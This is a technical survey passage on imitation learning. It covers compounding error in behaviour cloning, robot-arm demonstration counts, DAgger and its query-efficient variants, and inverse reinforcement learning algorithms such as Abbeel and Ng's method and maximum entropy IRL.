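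*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a cloned policy's errors can grow exponentially with the horizon, even when the expert and the dynamics are deterministic, smooth and stable. In some such tasks, any algorithm that learns a simple, smooth policy produces one whose error during its own runs is exponentially larger than the best achievable error on the expert's states. A disturbance would fade quickly under the dynamics alone, but the learned policy can amplify it by reacting wrongly. If a deviation grew by 10% per step, an error of one millimetre would become about 12 centimetres after 50 steps and nearly 14 metres after 100.

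Even with more flexible policies, including ones that can represent several good actions, the error either still grows exponentially or shrinks more slowly with additional data than the error on the expert's states does. If the dynamics may be unstable, any method that learns only from recordings has exponentially growing error in the worst case. For discrete actions, however, compounding error is at most polynomial in H.

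These results describe the worst case. Walker2d also has continuous actions, and its learner showed no such growth over 500 steps. These results still mean that a guarantee for text or video games can't be assumed to hold for a robot arm, and that low error on recorded states is weaker evidence of good performance for the arm.

### From 12 to 200 demonstrations on a robot arm

None of these formulas gives a practical number for a particular robot. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, measured one for an SO-101, an arm whose parts cost a few hundred dollars. The robot had to put a green ball into a basket and ignore two red balls. One operator recorded the demonstrations by teleoperation. They averaged 17 seconds, so 100 of them take about 28 minutes to record, not counting the time spent putting the balls back.

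Cowling trained each of four policies on 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200 demonstrations, with each smaller set included in the larger ones. ACT and Diffusion Policy learned the robot's movements from these demonstrations alone. Cowling fine-tuned SmolVLA and π0.5, which had already been trained on demonstrations from other robots. Each trained model attempted the same ten arrangements of the balls, with 30 seconds for each. The table gives the number of successes.

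| Policy | 12 demonstrations | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 1 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 18 of 40 | 37 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
| π0.5 | 16 of 40 | 28 of 40 | 27 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 29 of 40 |
| SmolVLA | 2 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 21 of 40 | 14 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Diffusion Policy, idle start removed | 0 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 25 of 50 | 6 of 30 | 12 of 30 |

With more demonstrations, ACT went from almost never succeeding to succeeding more than nine times in ten. In recordings of a larger set of attempts, 60 for each number of demonstrations, the version trained on 12 demonstrations closed its gripper in the wrong place 47 times. With 25 or 50 demonstrations, it usually reached the ball but often lost its grip. With 100, it reached the ball in 59 attempts and delivered it in 51.

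ACT also predicts 100 actions at a time and carries them all out before predicting again. At 30 actions a second, a 30-second attempt takes only about nine predictions, so there are fewer points at which an unfamiliar image can cause a mistake. But the arm cannot react to anything new for about three seconds at a time.

With 25 demonstrations, π0.5 succeeded in 70% of attempts, a rate that ACT needed between 50 and 100 demonstrations to reach. π0.5's earlier training evidently replaced some of the demonstrations for this task, but people had to record that earlier data too. Giving π0.5 more than 25 demonstrations made little difference. The arm nearly always reached the ball, and most of its failures came from a poor grip or from knocking the ball away.

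Cowling's results are clearer for small datasets than for large ones. The advantage of π0.5 at 12 and 25 demonstrations is well beyond chance, but ACT's lead at 100 and 200 could be due to chance. Forty attempts leave an uncertainty of about 15 percentage points either way, and repeat tests of the same model differed by two successes in ten on average. Training length was fixed, so a model trained on 200 demonstrations saw each image about 17 times less often than one trained on 12. Longer training might have raised the results at 100 and 200. The tests covered a single task and took place in dimmer light than the recordings.

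Some failures had little to do with the number of demonstrations. The operator typically waited 2.8 seconds before moving, and Diffusion Policy apparently learned to wait too. Trained on the original recordings, it failed to start moving in 106 of 110 attempts. After Cowling cut the idle period from each demonstration, this happened in 15 of 150. SmolVLA, also trained on the uncut recordings, failed to start in 94 of 200 attempts, which explains why its success rate fell after 50 demonstrations. When it did start, it succeeded 66% of the time with 50 demonstrations and 71% with 200.

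How Cowling fine-tuned π0.5 mattered even more. The version in the table trained about 17% of the model's weights and succeeded in 130 of 200 attempts overall. An earlier version trained only 0.07% of them, using small add-on matrices called low-rank adapters, and succeeded in 4 of 110. Raising the learning rate tenfold took one model from no successes in ten attempts to five, so the adapters were not necessarily too small for the task. But at the original learning rate, the adapter version did no better with 200 demonstrations than with 12.

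## Asking the expert to label the learner's own states

Demonstrations rarely show how to recover from a mistake, because a good expert makes few. In 2011 Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), in which the learner acts and makes mistakes, and the expert gives the right action for the states the learner reaches.

### DAgger, line by line

The algorithm needs an expert who can give an action for any state, and an ordinary supervised learning method.

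1. Start with an empty dataset D and any policy π₁.
2. In round i, toss a weighted coin at every step of the run. With probability β_i the expert's action controls the next step, and otherwise the action of the current policy π_i does.
3. Record every state that these runs visit.
4. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states, whoever was in control at the time.
5. Add the new pairs to D and keep all the old ones.
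6. Train the next policy, π_{i+1}, on the whole of D.
7. After N rounds, return the policy that does best on validation data.

Ross and colleagues usually set β₁ to 1, which makes the first round ordinary BC. In the simplest version, β is 0 from then on, so the learner chooses every action and the expert only supplies labels. β can instead be reduced gradually, so that the expert still takes some of the actions while the learner's policy is poor. This keeps early policies from filling the dataset with states that a better policy would never reach.

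Step 5 matters because a policy trained only on the latest states could forget what it learned earlier. If the car drifted to the right-hand kerb in round two, the new labels would mostly be "steer left", and a policy trained on those alone might steer left even in the middle of the lane. Training on the data from every round gives the policy that would have done best over all the rounds so far. For suitable loss functions, the average loss of the policies chosen this way approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight.

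### The guarantee and recoverability

After enough rounds, at least one of the policies satisfies

J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ μHε + a constant

Here ε is the error rate of the best candidate policy on the states the learners visited during training, whereas the ε in the H²ε bound is measured on the expert's states. "Enough" means on the order of μH rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors and assuming unlimited runs per round.

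The core of the proof again compares runs that the learner and the expert share, but now the learner starts and the expert finishes. In one run the expert takes over after step k, and in the other it takes over one step earlier. Both runs reach step k in the same states, the ones the learner's own actions lead to. If the learner and the expert would choose the same action at step k, the runs do not differ. If they would choose different actions, the expert still chooses every later action in both runs, so the loss is at most μ, the recoverability. Summing over the H steps gives μHε.

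If the error rate is 0.1% over the 600-step drive and μ is 6 points, DAgger loses at most 3.6 points plus the constant, compared with 360 under the H²ε bound. On the cliff road, where μ is close to 600, DAgger's limit is also about 360, so interaction does not improve the bound. Ross and colleagues expect μ to be small when the expert can return within a few steps to the states it would have visited anyway.

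The two error rates may differ, because the learner's states are more varied than the expert's and a small network may fit them less well. The bound also assumes that the expert's labels are as good in unfamiliar states as in familiar ones.

### Super Tux Kart and Super Mario Bros.

Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, with a linear rule that steered five times a second. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off anywhere. A person labelled about 1,000 states per lap, and each of the 20 rounds added one lap. As in Bagnell's racing game, extra recordings did not help plain BC, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds and never fell off after 15. Those 15 laps required about 15,000 labels, or 50 minutes of play.

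The second test was Super Mario Bros., with 5,000 labels in each of 20 rounds. The expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the result of every button press. BC again stopped improving, and its Mario often got stuck against an obstacle. The planner always jumped well before obstacles, so its recordings contained no examples of what to do right next to one. DAgger's policies reached those positions, the planner labelled the correct actions there, and the policies learned to get free. They travelled an average of about 3,000 units per stage, and a full stage is 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

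Leaving the planner in control some of the time helped slightly in this game. With β halved each round, the average distance was 3,030, compared with 2,980 when the learner played alone from the second round. Ross and colleagues suggest that an early policy playing alone produced a lot of data in which Mario was stuck in one spot.

The 100,000 labels took no human time. A person labelling at the game's five decisions a second would have needed more than five hours of continuous play.

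DAgger helps less when mistakes have little effect on later inputs. On a handwriting task where the only prediction fed back into the model was the previous letter, it raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%.

### Labelling without being in control

DAgger needs an expert available throughout training, and labelling is harder for the expert than demonstrating. A driver normally turns the wheel, sees how the car responds and corrects. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, point out that this feedback disappears when β is 0, since the car never carries out the human's action. When β is between 0 and 1, the car carries out the human's actions only some of the time, which feels like a delay in the controls. People respond by overcorrecting, and over time they may start to drive differently from usual. Raising β gives the human more control but also brings the method closer to BC.

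Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, add that constant labelling quickly exhausts a human driver. Some states are also hard to judge. A driver who would never have entered a particular skid may not know the right way out of it without trying.

While DAgger collects data, an unfinished policy is in control. Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) found in *DART* that, on a simulated walking humanoid, these policies earned over 80% less reward than the expert. In a simulator such failures only take up time, but a real humanoid would fall often during training.

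Retraining adds computation. Laskey and colleagues retrained DAgger's policy after every run, and when they retrained less often to save time, the policy performed worse on two of four tasks.

### Letting the learner or the expert choose the moment

Most labels in an ordinary DAgger round are for states the learner already handles well. Zhang and Cho's SafeDAgger trains a second network to predict, from the features the learner extracts from the camera image, whether the learner's steering would differ from the expert's by more than a set amount. When it predicts that it would, the expert steers instead, and only those states receive labels.

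Zhang and Cho tested SafeDAgger in a racing simulator with 40 other cars on the track. The expert was a rule-based program with direct access to the cars' positions. SafeDAgger used 30,000, 30,000 and 10,000 labels in three rounds. DAgger's runs produced up to 390,000 states per round, all of which the original algorithm would label. To compare the two methods with equal numbers of labels, Zhang and Cho trained DAgger on random selections of the same size as SafeDAgger's. SafeDAgger still learned much faster, so the states it chose were evidently more useful per label than random ones. After the third round, its policy had a perfect record on the test tracks.

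The second network needs its own labelled states. The expert also has to be ready to take over at any moment, which a program can do but a person can't without warning. Zhang and Cho also trained a version that predicted one second ahead whether the expert would need to take over, and the results were similar.

HG-DAgger lets the human decide when to take over, as is now common on robots. The human has full control during a takeover, and only the actions they take then enter the dataset.

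Kelly and colleagues compared HG-DAgger with DAgger and BC on a two-lane road where a car had to weave between stationary vehicles. All three methods began with the same 10,000 labels and added about 2,000 in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger's policies left the road and hit obstacles less often for the same number of labels. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the learner had control most of the time. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent delay in the controls had begun to make the human labels less accurate.

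The label count leaves out the time spent watching. A person must watch all of the learner's driving to label a small part of it, and must spot danger quickly enough to react. The tests on a real car took two people, an expert to take over from the learner and a safety driver to guard against mistakes by either.

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, count the interruptions as well as the labels. They define the burden on the human as

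B = C_s × (L + I)

where C_s is the number of times the human has to take over in a run, L is the time lost in switching to and from human control, and I is the average number of actions per takeover. Suppose a switch costs 20 steps. Ten takeovers of five actions each have a burden of 250 steps, while two takeovers of 25 actions have a burden of 90. Both produce 50 labels.

ThriftyDAgger calls the human when a state is unfamiliar, or when it is familiar but risky. To detect unfamiliar states, the program trains several policies on different samples of the data and measures how much their actions disagree. A state is risky if the robot's chance of finishing the task from there is low, according to a learned estimate. Moving a spoon close to somebody's mouth, for example, requires precision however often the robot has done it. The human sets a budget for how often to be called, and the program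 derives its thresholds from that. It returns control only when the risk has fallen well below the level that triggered the call, which makes takeovers longer but fewer.

In a study by Hoque and colleagues, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while doing a separate concentration task. Compared with the next best method, ThriftyDAgger improved the robots' performance by 80% and the people's by 58%. The sample is small, but the design accounts for the other work an expert on call could be doing, which label counts don't measure.

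### Choosing states after the run

A robot can avoid interrupting the expert by finishing its run before asking for labels. Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2025) describe such a method, CRSAIL, in *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction*. For each state in a finished run, CRSAIL measures the distance to the fifth-nearest labelled state. If that distance exceeds a threshold, it asks the expert to label the state.

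Conformal prediction, a statistical technique for setting thresholds from data, determines the cut-off. The initial BC policy first runs without labels, and the program ranks the states it visits by their distance from the labelled states. A setting α then fixes the share of those visited states that would have triggered a question. Firouzkouhi and colleagues used values of 0.93 and 0.95, so the learner would at first ask about nearly every state. As labelled states accumulate, fewer new states are far from all of them, and the learner asks less often. The formal guarantee on the share of questions does not hold during training, because it assumes that future states resemble those from the initial run, and the policy keeps changing.

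The experiments used trained neural networks as experts on three simulated tasks: balancing a double pendulum, pushing an object with a robot arm, and hopping on one leg. The table gives label counts as a percentage of DAgger's, averaged over five starting dataset sizes. EnsembleDAgger is an older method that relies on disagreement between several policies, with fixed thresholds. "Whole training" counts all labels within a fixed number of environment steps. "To expert level" counts labels until the learner first averaged 95% of the expert's return, and leaves out runs that never did.

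| Method | Pendulum, whole training | Pendulum, to expert level | Pushing, whole training | Pushing, to expert level | Hopping, whole training | Hopping, to expert level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnsembleDAgger | 10% | 34% | 54% | 61% | 86% | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 10% | 16% | 65% | 181% | 28% | 41% |
| CRSAIL | 3% | 11% | 28% | 45% | 37% | 63% |

CRSAIL's savings are smaller when labels are counted only until the learner reaches expert level, because DAgger keeps querying the expert about every state long after it has learned the task. Stopping DAgger at the right time would therefore save many labels by itself. CRSAIL still needed about half as many labels as DAgger on the pushing task and about a tenth as many on the pendulum, and it reached expert level in 74 of 75 runs.

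ThriftyDAgger did better on hopping but poorly on pushing, where only one run in five reached expert level with the largest starting dataset. The hopping expert often fell over, so being close to a state it had visited did not mean the learner was safe. Distance also doesn't indicate how precise an action needs to be, which ThriftyDAgger's risk estimate is meant to capture.

Batches suit a program or a simulator as expert. A person answering them would be back to judging states without being in control.

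### Disturbing the expert instead

DART, the method of Laskey and colleagues, collects recovery examples without letting the learner act, by adding random noise to the expert's controls during demonstrations. In driving, for example, the noise pulls the car slightly to one side, the driver corrects, and the correction goes into the dataset. The label is the action the driver intended, not the noisy one the car carried out. Pomerleau's shifted camera images also provided recovery examples, but they required a formula to calculate the correct steering, which the expert supplies in DART.

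DART matches the noise to the learner's errors, because too little noise leaves out the recovery states and too much makes the task impossible. It first trains a policy on a few ordinary demonstrations and measures how far that policy's actions are from the expert's. It then gives the noise a pattern similar to those errors, scaled up if the final policy is likely to make larger errors in use. Noise of a standard size and shape performed badly in the paper's tests.

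DART did as well as DAgger on four simulated walking and running tasks in which the expert was a program. On the humanoid, collecting data with DART reduced the expert's reward by only 5%, and the computation took a third as long as DAgger's.

Four people then taught a real robot to clear a path through a crowded cupboard to a bottle of mustard. Each policy learned from 40 demonstrations, the first ten without added noise. When the other 30 also had no added noise, the robot succeeded 49% of the time. When they had noise with three times the variance of the measured errors, it succeeded 79% of the time. Doubling that variance reduced success to 72%, possibly because the people could not handle that much disturbance.

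The expert can therefore record everything in two sittings, with one round of training in between. However, the noise makes demonstrating less comfortable and adds some risk, which would be hard to justify on a motorway. In their theory, Laskey and colleagues also assume that the noise does not change how the expert acts, which they admit may be untrue of people. The noise would not help if the learner could copy the expert perfectly from the available data.

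### One label per run

STAGGER, the algorithm by Li and Zhang that asks for a single label per run, is the clearest case of buying fewer labels with more practice. If the expert is deterministic and the policy class contains the expert's policy, its loss is at most of the order of

μH log|Π| / n

where n is the number of interactive labels. The same money buys Cn recorded labels, or Cn/H whole demonstrations, and BC's limit with those is of the order of RH log|Π| / (Cn). STAGGER's limit is lower when C is below R/μ.

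Suppose a task has 1,000 steps, a highest possible return R of 1,000 and a μ of 10, so that R/μ is 100. There are a million candidate policies, and the budget covers 100 ordinary demonstrations, which contain 100,000 recorded labels. Ignoring constant factors, the limit on BC's loss is about 138 points. If an interactive label costs ten times as much as a recorded one, the budget covers 10,000 of them, and the limit on STAGGER's loss is about 14 points. At a hundred times the cost, the two limits are equal, and beyond that BC's is lower.

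STAGGER's 10,000 labels also require 10,000 runs, which this comparison leaves out. Even if each run stops at the state to be labelled, on average halfway through, the runs total five million steps. At ten steps a second, the learner would run for nearly six days, with an expert available throughout.

Li and Zhang compared STAGGER with BC on four simulated robot tasks of 1,000 steps, using neural networks as experts. On several tasks, STAGGER matched or exceeded BC with half as many labels, though its advantage was smaller on the two easier tasks. Some of the difference may have arisen because STAGGER's labelled states were more varied, as each came from a different run, while BC's were taken in order along each demonstration, where neighbouring states are very similar.

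The mixed version, WARM-STAGGER, starts with the candidate policies that agree with all the recorded demonstrations, then asks the expert for one label per run to choose among them. Its guarantee is nearly as good as that of the better of the two methods alone, and in some tasks it needs far fewer labels than either. Li and Zhang's example has a path along a cliff edge, where any wrong step is fatal, and a safe slope that the expert visits only occasionally. A wrong step on the slope leads to a rest area, and the learner has to know the way back from there.

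The expert never enters the rest area, so BC's demonstrations don't cover it and its learner gets trapped there. STAGGER's early policies keep falling off the cliff and rarely get far enough to learn anything else. The mixed version learns the path from demonstrations, then learns the way out of the rest area by asking the expert a few questions.

On the robot tasks, Li and Zhang gave each method a budget equivalent to 400 or 1,200 recorded labels, and spent between an eighth and a half of the mixed version's budget on demonstrations. When an interactive label counted as one recorded label, the mixed version did about as well as STAGGER, and better on one task. When it counted as two, the mixed version did best overall with a suitable share of demonstrations.

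### When the learner cannot copy the expert

Foster and colleagues found that interaction does not help in general, but their finding applies when the policy class contains the expert's policy. Often the class does not contain it, because the learner has less information than the expert or a smaller network.

*Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau, 2026) studied the first case, using optimisation programs as experts for assigning patients to physicians as the patients arrived. DAgger brought clear gains mainly when the expert knew all the future arrivals, which the learner could not. When the expert did not know the future either, one batch of demonstrations was enough to generalise well. The best policies came from experts that planned for several possible futures, so choosing a more suitable expert helped more than repeatedly querying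 an unsuitable one. Letting the optimiser stop within 2% of the best solution roughly halved the computation per label, with little effect on quality.

DAgger treats all disagreements with the expert alike, although a learner that must make some mistakes should make harmless ones. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, give the example of a car near a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert holds the wheel straight, which is easy to imitate. A learner that only minimises disagreements may therefore learn to drive off the cliff.

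AggreVaTe measures the cost that follows each action. The learner drives up to a random moment and tries an action, the expert finishes the run, and the cost of the rest of the run becomes the training example. This requires a measurable cost, and the expert may have to drive for hundreds of steps to produce a single example. The method can also mislead a weak learner. If the expert can handle a narrow shortcut between two cliffs, the training examples will give the shortcut a low cost, and a learner that cannot handle it will take it anyway.

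AggreVaTe estimates the expert's value function, Q(s, a), which is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then letting the expert continue. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) show in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* that a learner can use this function with only action labels, without measured costs or rewards. Their algorithm, OVI, needs a set of candidate value functions that contains the expert's, but the learner need not be able to represent the expert's policy.

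The value function can be much simpler than the policy. Suppose a driver passes a fallen branch on the left or the right depending on the number plate of the nearest parked car. A learner would have to read number plates to copy this. But if both sides are equally good, the value function only has to account for where the branch is, and a learner that always goes left does as well as the driver.

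OVI rests on an exact formula for the imitation gap:

J(π_E) − J(π) = sum over all steps of E[Q(s, a_E) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is a state the learner reaches, a_E is the expert's action there, and a is the learner's. Recoverability is an upper bound on each of these differences. The true Q is unknown, but it is one of the candidates. If the expert's actions are not much better than the learner's under any candidate, they are not much better under the true Q, so the gap must be small.

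The algorithm learns the policy one step at a time. To learn step h, it runs the policies already learned for the earlier steps and asks the expert for an action in each state it reaches. It then alternates between finding the candidate value function that most favours the expert's actions over the learner's and shifting the learner's probabilities towards actions with a high value under that function. The final policy for the step is the average of the policies from all these rounds.

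Viano and colleagues prove that if the learner knows only that the expert's value function is among a set of candidates, any method that relies on recorded demonstrations may need more of them as the number of states grows. This holds even for tasks with two steps and two candidates. A learner that earns the same return as the expert by a different route reaches states that the recordings do not cover, so it has to be able to ask the expert about them.

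In experiments on four standard control tasks, the expert network had two layers of 64 units, and the learners had between 2 and 64 units per layer. With 64 units per layer, BC and DAgger both did well. Both deteriorated as the learner shrank, while OVI still performed well with two units per layer. An earlier method that learns values from recordings alone also fell behind, so neither interaction nor value functions alone explained OVI's result. Distillation likewise has a small model learn from a larger one.

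The guarantee requires a number of labels that grows with the fifth power of the horizon and a number of environment steps that grows with the sixth. One variant lowers the growth in labels to the third power but does not reduce the number of runs. The experiments used a simplified version of OVI that does not learn a separate policy for every step, and the proof does not cover this version.

Viano and colleagues also show that knowing the reward function cannot replace knowing the value function. The reward function shows which states are good but not which actions lead to them, so the learner has to find those actions by asking the expert or by experimenting in the environment.

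## Inverse reinforcement learning and the training loop inside it

IRL infers a reward function from the expert's behaviour, so the learner can find good actions by planning or practising instead of asking the expert.

### One behaviour, many rewards

Ng and Russell (2000) gave the problem its standard form, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* summarises. The learner knows the states, the actions, the dynamics and the expert's policy, and must find a reward function R for which that policy is optimal. R depends only on the state. A reward t steps in the future counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor γ is below 1.

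Let V(s) be the expert's expected return from state s, with future rewards discounted in this way. The reward for being in the present state is the same whatever the expert does next. As Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a university lecture, shows, the expert's action is therefore optimal if no other action leads to next states with a higher average V. If P_E is the table of next-state probabilities under the expert's actions and P_a is the table for another action a, the condition is

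(P_E − P_a)V ≥ 0, where V = (I − γP_E)⁻¹R

and it must hold in every state for every a. (I is the identity matrix, and the second formula adds up the expert's discounted rewards.)

Suppose the car has only two states, in the lane and on the verge. Steering always takes it to the lane, letting go of the wheel always takes it to the verge, and the expert always steers. The condition then reduces to R(lane) ≥ R(verge). A reward of 1 in the lane and 0 on the verge satisfies it, but so do 100 and 99, or 0 and −1,000. Zero in both states also satisfies it, because all policies then have the same return, which makes the expert's policy optimal along with every other.

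Ng and Russell used linear programming to choose among the solutions. Their program searches for a reward that makes the expert's action much better than the next best one, limits the size of the rewards, and adds a penalty that favours zero reward in most states. With rewards between −1 and 1 and no penalty, it would give the lane 1 and the verge −1. A large enough penalty would make the reward zero everywhere again. The researchers chose these preferences, and the expert's behaviour does not confirm them.

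### Abbeel and Ng's algorithm

In most applications, the learner has a few recorded runs instead of the expert's whole policy. Abbeel and Ng showed that the learner can then match the expert's performance without identifying the right reward.

They describe each state by k features, φ(s), each between 0 and 1. One feature might be 1 when the car is in the right-hand lane and 0 otherwise. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, w·φ(s), with unknown weights w. The feature expectations of a policy, μ(π), are the average discounted totals of each feature over a run:

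μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

The policy's expected return is then w·μ(π). If the learner's feature expectations are within a distance ε of the expert's, μ_E, their returns differ by at most ε for every set of weights of length 1 or less, including the unknown true weights. The algorithm therefore tries to match μ_E.

1. Estimate μ_E by averaging over the recorded runs.
2. Pick any policy and calculate its feature expectations.
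3. Find the weights for which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin, t.
4. If t is at most ε, stop.
5. Use RL to find the best policy for the reward with those weights.
6. Calculate the new policy's feature expectations, add it to the list and return to step 3.

Step 5 is the inner loop. It usually produces a policy that does well on whatever the earlier policies did badly on. For example, if the earlier policies all hit other cars and the expert did not, step 3 puts a large negative weight on collisions, and step 5 produces a policy that avoids them.

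When the algorithm stops, there are no permitted weights under which the expert outperforms every policy on the list by more than ε. At least one policy must therefore be nearly as good as the expert under the true reward, but the algorithm can't identify which one. A person can choose by watching the policies drive. Alternatively, the program can pick a policy at random before each run, using probabilities that bring the average features as close as possible to the expert's. The averages for this mixture are close to the expert's even if none of its policies drives like the expert.

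Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of rounds is at most of the order of

k / ((1 − γ)ε)² × log(k / ((1 − γ)ε))

and that, for a success probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to record

m ≥ 2k / ((1 − γ)ε)² × log(2k/δ)

demonstrations. The highest possible return is 1/(1 − γ), so (1 − γ)ε is the permitted loss as a fraction of it. With 15 features, a permitted loss of 10% and 95% confidence, the formulas give about 19,000 demonstrations and, ignoring constants, 7,500 rounds. Halving the permitted loss requires four times as many demonstrations. But neither formula contains the number of states, which determines how many demonstrations BC needs in Rajaraman and colleagues' analysis.

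### A grid and a motorway

In practice, the algorithm needed far less than these limits. Abbeel and Ng first tested it on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square blocks with one feature each. Only a few blocks carried a reward, and 30% of moves failed and sent the learner in a random direction. The learner came close to the expert's performance with a few demonstrations. A learner that copied the expert in familiar cells and guessed elsewhere needed far more demonstrations, because runs could start in any of the 16,384 cells. Two simpler policies, one using the same action probabilities throughout a block and the other using the same action, never reached the expert's level.

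The test favoured IRL because the expert was optimal and the features could express the true reward exactly. The learner also knew the dynamics and solved each RL problem exactly by calculation. If the features can only approximate the true reward, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest error in that approximation.

The second test was a simulated motorway on which the learner's car travelled at 25 metres per second, faster than all the others. It could drive in any of three lanes or off the road on either side. The 15 features recorded the car's lane and the distance to the nearest car in it. One of the researchers demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, which produced 1,200 samples per style at ten a second. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds per style, and Abbeel and Ng picked a policy by inspection.

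The learner imitated all five styles. The "nice" driver never hit anything and spent 60% of the time in the right-hand lane. The learner also spent 60% of the time there and was in a collision 0.01% of the time. The "nasty" driver tried to hit as many cars as possible and was in a collision 12% of the time, compared with 13% for the learner. The weights on collisions also made sense, since they were negative for the nice style and large and positive for the nasty one. Two minutes of driving were enough because the algorithm only had to estimate 15 averages, but it had to solve 30 RL problems for each style.

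### Maximum entropy IRL

Many policies and mixtures of policies can match the expert's averages. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) chooses among them using a general rule of statistics: of all the probability distributions that fit the data, take the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread. This distribution favours no trajectory over another beyond what the averages require.

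Let f(ζ) be the feature totals of a trajectory ζ, without discounting, and let f_E be the expert's average totals. The task is to maximise the entropy −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ), subject to two constraints: the probabilities add up to 1, and the average of f(ζ) equals f_E. Attaching a multiplier to each constraint and setting the derivative with respect to P(ζ) to zero gives

−log P(ζ) − 1 + w·f(ζ) + c = 0

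where w contains the multipliers for the features and c is the multiplier for the total. Solving for P(ζ) gives

P(ζ) = exp(w·f(ζ)) / Z(w)

where Z(w) is the sum of exp(w·f(ζ)) over all trajectories. The multipliers w act as reward weights, so the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its reward. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and one extra point of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. An expert who sometimes takes a slightly worse route therefore causes no contradiction.

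Some earlier models applied the exponential rule to each action separately. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination, and two of them share their first street. Such a model gives the route with its own first street a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each, while the maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of one third.

To find the weights, Ziebart and colleagues maximise the average log probability of the demonstrations, which is w·f_E − log Z(w). The derivative of log Z(w) is the sum of P(ζ)f(ζ) over all trajectories, so the gradient is

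f_E − Σ P(ζ) f(ζ)

The gradient is the expert's feature counts minus the learner's expected feature counts. If taxi drivers average eight miles of motorway per trip and the model predicts five, the update raises the weight for motorway miles. The two counts are equal at the best weights. Weights of zero are no longer automatically a solution, because they make all trajectories equally likely, and random driving rarely matches the expert's averages.

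The first term comes straight from the recordings and never changes. The second describes how the learner would behave under the current weights, so it has to be calculated again after every update. Listing all the trajectories is hopeless, since three choices at each of 50 junctions already give about 7 × 10²³ routes. Ziebart and colleagues instead use two passes through the states:

1. The backward pass starts at the end of the run and works towards the beginning. For each state and action, it adds up the exponentials of the rewards of all the ways to continue. An action's share of the total for its state is the probability that the learner takes it.
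2. The forward pass begins with the starting state and uses these probabilities to calculate how often the learner visits every state. Multiplying the visits by the features gives the second term of the gradient.

The backward pass solves a planning problem, which requires the dynamics. If the dynamics are unknown, the learner has to train a policy by RL and estimate the feature counts from runs in the environment.

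The derivation is exact only for deterministic dynamics. For random dynamics, Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation that assumes chance has little effect on behaviour. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that maximising the entropy of whole trajectories would also favour actions with uncertain outcomes, which may be risky. A later version by Ziebart counts only the randomness in the learner's own choices. The algorithm Gleave and Toyer derive for this version still has an inner loop, because it finds the exact best policy for the current weights before each small change to them.

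### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on GPS recordings from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Over 12 weeks, the drivers covered more than 100,000 miles and spent over 3,000 hours driving. The road network had more than 300,000 segments, which served as states, and 900,000 possible transitions between them. Software divided the recordings into about 13,000 trips, and the researchers discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained on a fifth of the remaining trips, or about 1,850, and tested on the other 7,403.

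The reward had 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. All trips shared the same reward weights, though their destinations differed. The model was given the start and destination of each test trip, and its most likely route shared an average of 78.8% of its distance with the driver's route. The match was at least 90% in 53.0% of trips. On the same two measures, predicting the fastest route gave 72.4% and 43.1%, while the best of the other IRL models gave 77.7% and 50.8%. Much of the improvement over the fastest route thus came from learning the drivers' preferences at all, and the maximum entropy model added a smaller gain.

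Even with a known map and no chance events, the researchers simplified planning during training. They considered only a fixed set of reasonably good routes for each trip, which made the calculation much faster.

### What the inner loop costs

Suppose the lane-keeping car learns its reward in 200 updates. One run still lasts 600 steps.

If the dynamics are known, the updates require computation but no driving. If the car's possible situations are divided into 10,000 states, with five steering angles in each and ten possible next states for each angle, there are 500,000 transitions. A backward pass over 600 steps takes 300 million small calculations, and so does the forward pass. The 200 updates therefore need 120 billion calculations, which take two minutes on a processor that does a billion a second.

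If the dynamics are unknown, the learner has to drive:

environment steps = reward updates × runs per update × H

With 1,000 runs per update, the total is 200 × 1,000 × 600, or 120 million steps. A real car making ten decisions a second would need 139 days of nonstop driving to complete them. At Gigapixel's 50,000 simulated steps a second, they would take 40 minutes.

A thousand runs, or 600,000 steps, may be far too few for a harder task. If each reward update needed a billion steps, 200 updates would take 46 days even in Gigapixel. Starting each inner loop from the previous policy saves some of this time, because one update changes the reward only slightly.

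Planning can take a lot of computation even when the dynamics are known, because the number of states grows quickly as the description gets more detailed. A robot described by six quantities with 20 possible values each has 64 million states, and one described by camera images has far more. The exact passes suit road maps and small grids, but for most robots, even a researcher with a perfect simulator has to use RL or an approximate planner.

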